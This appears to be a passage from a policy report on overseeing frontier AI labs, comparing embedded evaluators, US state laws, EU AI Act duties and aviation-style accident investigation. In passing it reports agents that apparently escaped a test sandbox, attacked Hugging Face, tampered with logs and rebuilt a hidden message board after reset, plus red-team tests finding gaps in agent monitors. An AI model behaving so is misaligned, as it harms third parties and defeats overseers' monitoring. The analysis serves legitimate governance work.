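| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
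| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI may request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them |
| Further limits on publication | None announced | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove much of the reasoning behind them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. Readers know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what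 it showed.

OpenAI's restrictions are tighter. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is unfortunate because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model.

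In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticised how little the assessors could learn from ordinary conversation. None of them can read OpenAI's internal chat, and if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It is fair for a pilot to start small, but a list of approved employees is poorly suited to finding problems that the company doesn't know about.

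### What the evaluators have found

The first results are better than the terms might suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI that automates research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

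Evaluators have also tried to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside the two companies. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's in early 2026, and METR reports several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also found a number of vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. Each exercise took one or two people less than a month and produced useful findings about the safeguard that failed in the summer. OpenAI's embedded pilots are too recent to have produced any findings.

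### Independence without authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has too few people and too many friends in the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. An accountant with comparable ties would have to refuse the audit. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

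METR's review in May is a good answer to doubts about independence, since an organisation controlled by the company would probably not have told the public that the company's argument did not hold up. Funding may be the greater danger over time. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

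Gyges is right about authority, and more openness from the companies would not change that. In Burnat and Davidson's model, audits reduce harm because they expose the seller to punishment. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They should go to a regulator, but no agreement currently provides for that.

The law could require providers to give the AI Office unredacted reports of outside assessments. The AI Office has to protect confidential information, so a company could hardly object that competitors would read them. The Commission may not need a new law to get the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Anthropic must have seen those passages to redact them, so the Commission could request them under Article 91 of the AI Act.

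### Public capacity to check

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the civil society groups behind the November open letter to EU leaders, want officials to be able to verify companies' claims themselves. According to Uuk, they also want the Commission to use the rest of its powers after requesting information, up to removing a model from the market, and the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

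Verification by officials would solve the problems of payment and authority together, but it would require many staff. If the AI Office put six officials into each of five laboratories, as METR did at Anthropic, it would use 30 of the roughly 40 people in its unit for the most advanced models, leaving about ten to read every provider's Model Reports. The Office would need fewer officials if it contracted private evaluators to do the work, funded by industry fees, and had its own staff repeat a few of the tests.

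The state of evaluation science would also limit officials. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the maturity of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. An independent public body would still get wrong results from poor tests. Some claims are easier to check, such as whether a company used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, because its computing records should contain the answer. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more broadly that a government can impose limits on how companies develop AI and have independent auditors verify compliance.

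### Duties for models that nobody sells

Evaluators need access to unreleased models, and in Europe it is doubtful whether the provider of such a model has any duties. Three American states have instead based their rules on the developer. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

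A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the provision that extends risk assessment to "internal use". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

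New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets up an office to oversee them. Illinois has passed SB 315. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all require companies to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. California normally allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours.

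These laws do not let a state block a model's release, and their penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation, far less than the maximum fine under the AI Act. But California's law is ahead of the AI Act on the timing of duties, because a developer cannot postpone its duties on internal use by not releasing the model.

### Why the attack may not have counted

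The attack on Hugging Face began in California a little over six months after SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth requires no harm, but according to Arnold and Llerena it applies only if the model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, did so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and did so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

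Arnold and Llerena thought deception was arguable when they wrote in July, but little was known then about what the agents had done. In August it emerged that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, which looks very much like subverting the developer's monitoring.

Accounts of the law conflict on the second condition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company and attack a stranger.

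That leaves catastrophic risk, which under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to argue that agents which escape and break into a company have made such a disaster materially more likely. Many people would agree, but it makes little sense to require proof of this before anyone sends a report, since the report is meant to help the state find out whether it is true.

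Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that the work is not finished. The public cannot yet tell how often companies have reported under it, because the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports in confidence and does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### Report earlier and more often

Arnold and Llerena propose to widen the definition of a reportable event. A company would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, along with other events that reveal an unexpected ability in a dangerous field or a failure of safety measures. It could send a short notice first and the details later, so that staff were free to deal with the emergency. The authority would need the power to investigate and to adjust the definition as it learned which events mattered.

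If the law had covered escapes from test environments, and OpenAI had recognised one when its monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, its report would have been due in New York on 30 June, a week before the date from which OpenAI counts the attack. California's deadline would have been 12 July, one day before the attack ended. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened, and the staff who let the test continue might then have looked more closely, even if officials had done nothing with the report.

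Regular reports would cover the time between incidents. METR has long argued that a schedule is better than a deadline tied to release, because a company in a hurry to launch will rush its assessment. A schedule also doesn't depend on there being a release. California's quarterly summaries come close to this, but the developer decides what each assessment contains.

A duty to report problems rewards companies for not finding any. A laboratory that tests its agents thoroughly would report many alarming incidents, while a careless one would file a clean report every quarter. Arnold and Llerena propose that the law set a minimum standard for assessments, so that failing to look for problems is itself a breach, and that companies be able to submit some findings in anonymous or combined form. The minimum standard is more important, because an authority would find it hard to act on an alarming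 report without knowing which company sent it.

Europe could copy some of this without changing the AI Act. Küsters suggests using the Code of Practice, guidance or a separate mechanism to settle how companies should report incidents that occur in tests before release. A binding duty to report for companies that have not signed the Code would need new legislation. Sergey Lagodinsky told MLex that the Act would have to change if its research exemption covers such incidents, since the danger begins once a technology exists, even if customers cannot yet buy it.

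One fairly simple amendment would start the Article 55 duties when a provider must notify the Commission of a large training run. It should apply to any company that already has a model on the EU market, wherever it trains the next one. Otherwise a company could still avoid the duties by keeping its prototype in California.

### Accident investigation

A company's report describes an incident as the company understands it, or as it wants others to understand it. Küsters recommends looking at aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft, whether or not the aircraft has been sold. Under international rules, they work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and EU law keeps them separate from the bodies that certify aircraft and regulate airlines.

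A crash in New Mexico shows what this can add. On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet, not yet certified, crashed during a take-off test, killing the four people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the wing stalled at a lower angle near the ground than the company had calculated. Gulfstream, like OpenAI, had early warnings. The same prototype had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights, and the board concluded that a proper investigation of those events should have exposed the error.

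The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used a similar method, but the outside investigators took part at OpenAI's invitation, not under a legal requirement, and nothing obliges the next company to let them in. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR had published a proposal on which questions such investigators should answer and what access they might need.

Some of what the public knows came from a talk at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 5 August. Küsters recounts that two OpenAI employees said the company had found and reset the agents' secret message board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. They also said that the company had discovered the board through an unrelated outage, not through the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. OpenAI's written report later in August described a monitoring alert on 27 June. The two accounts may be compatible,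 because the alert need not have revealed the board, but an investigator with a right to the records could have settled the question.

Investigation comes too late for the first victims, and it can be slow. The board finished its work on the G650 in October 2012, 18 months after the crash and a month after the authorities had certified the aircraft. In 18 months an AI laboratory may have retired the model and trained several successors. An agent's records make investigation easier, however, because its written reasoning and every call it made may survive in full, while crash investigators have to reconstruct events from wreckage and flight data. The outside report on the Hugging Face attack appeared within weeks. Aviation investigators also publish a preliminary report after about 30 days and can recommend urgent measures at any time. This practice would suit AI better than waiting for a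 final report.

The investigators should not be part of the AI Office, because engineers would soon stop speaking frankly to officials who also prepared fines. A small separate body that could question staff and secure records, but not punish anyone, would learn more. The AI Office could still open its own case, with its own evidence. The body's recommendations would not be binding, but a company that ignored a published recommendation and had the same accident again would find it hard to claim that it had not been negligent.

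### The designs compared

Approval has the most direct effect on agents for sale but doesn't affect prototypes that stay in the laboratory. Duties on unreleased models have the most direct effect on those prototypes, but don't affect agents for sale unless someone checks the reports. The table assumes that each proposal is well designed.

| Design | Claims that nobody outside has tested | Action only once people use the agent | Changes after assessment | Too few officials |
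|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Closes this part if the authority examines the evidence itself | Closes it for agents on sale, not for internal use | Helps if the authority also approves a plan for changes | Makes it worse unless fees pay for more staff |
| Independent verification | Closes much of it if the full findings reach an authority | Gives early warning, but evaluators cannot stop a release | Helps while evaluators remain in the company | Helps if private evaluators do the work; public ones need more posts |
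| Duties for unreleased models | Helps little, because the company writes the reports | Moves duties and reports forward to internal use | Regular reports would reveal major changes | Adds reports that someone has to read |
| Accident investigation | Tests the company's account, but only after an incident | Covers accidents in tests, after they happen | Can trace an accident to a change | Needs a small body of its own |
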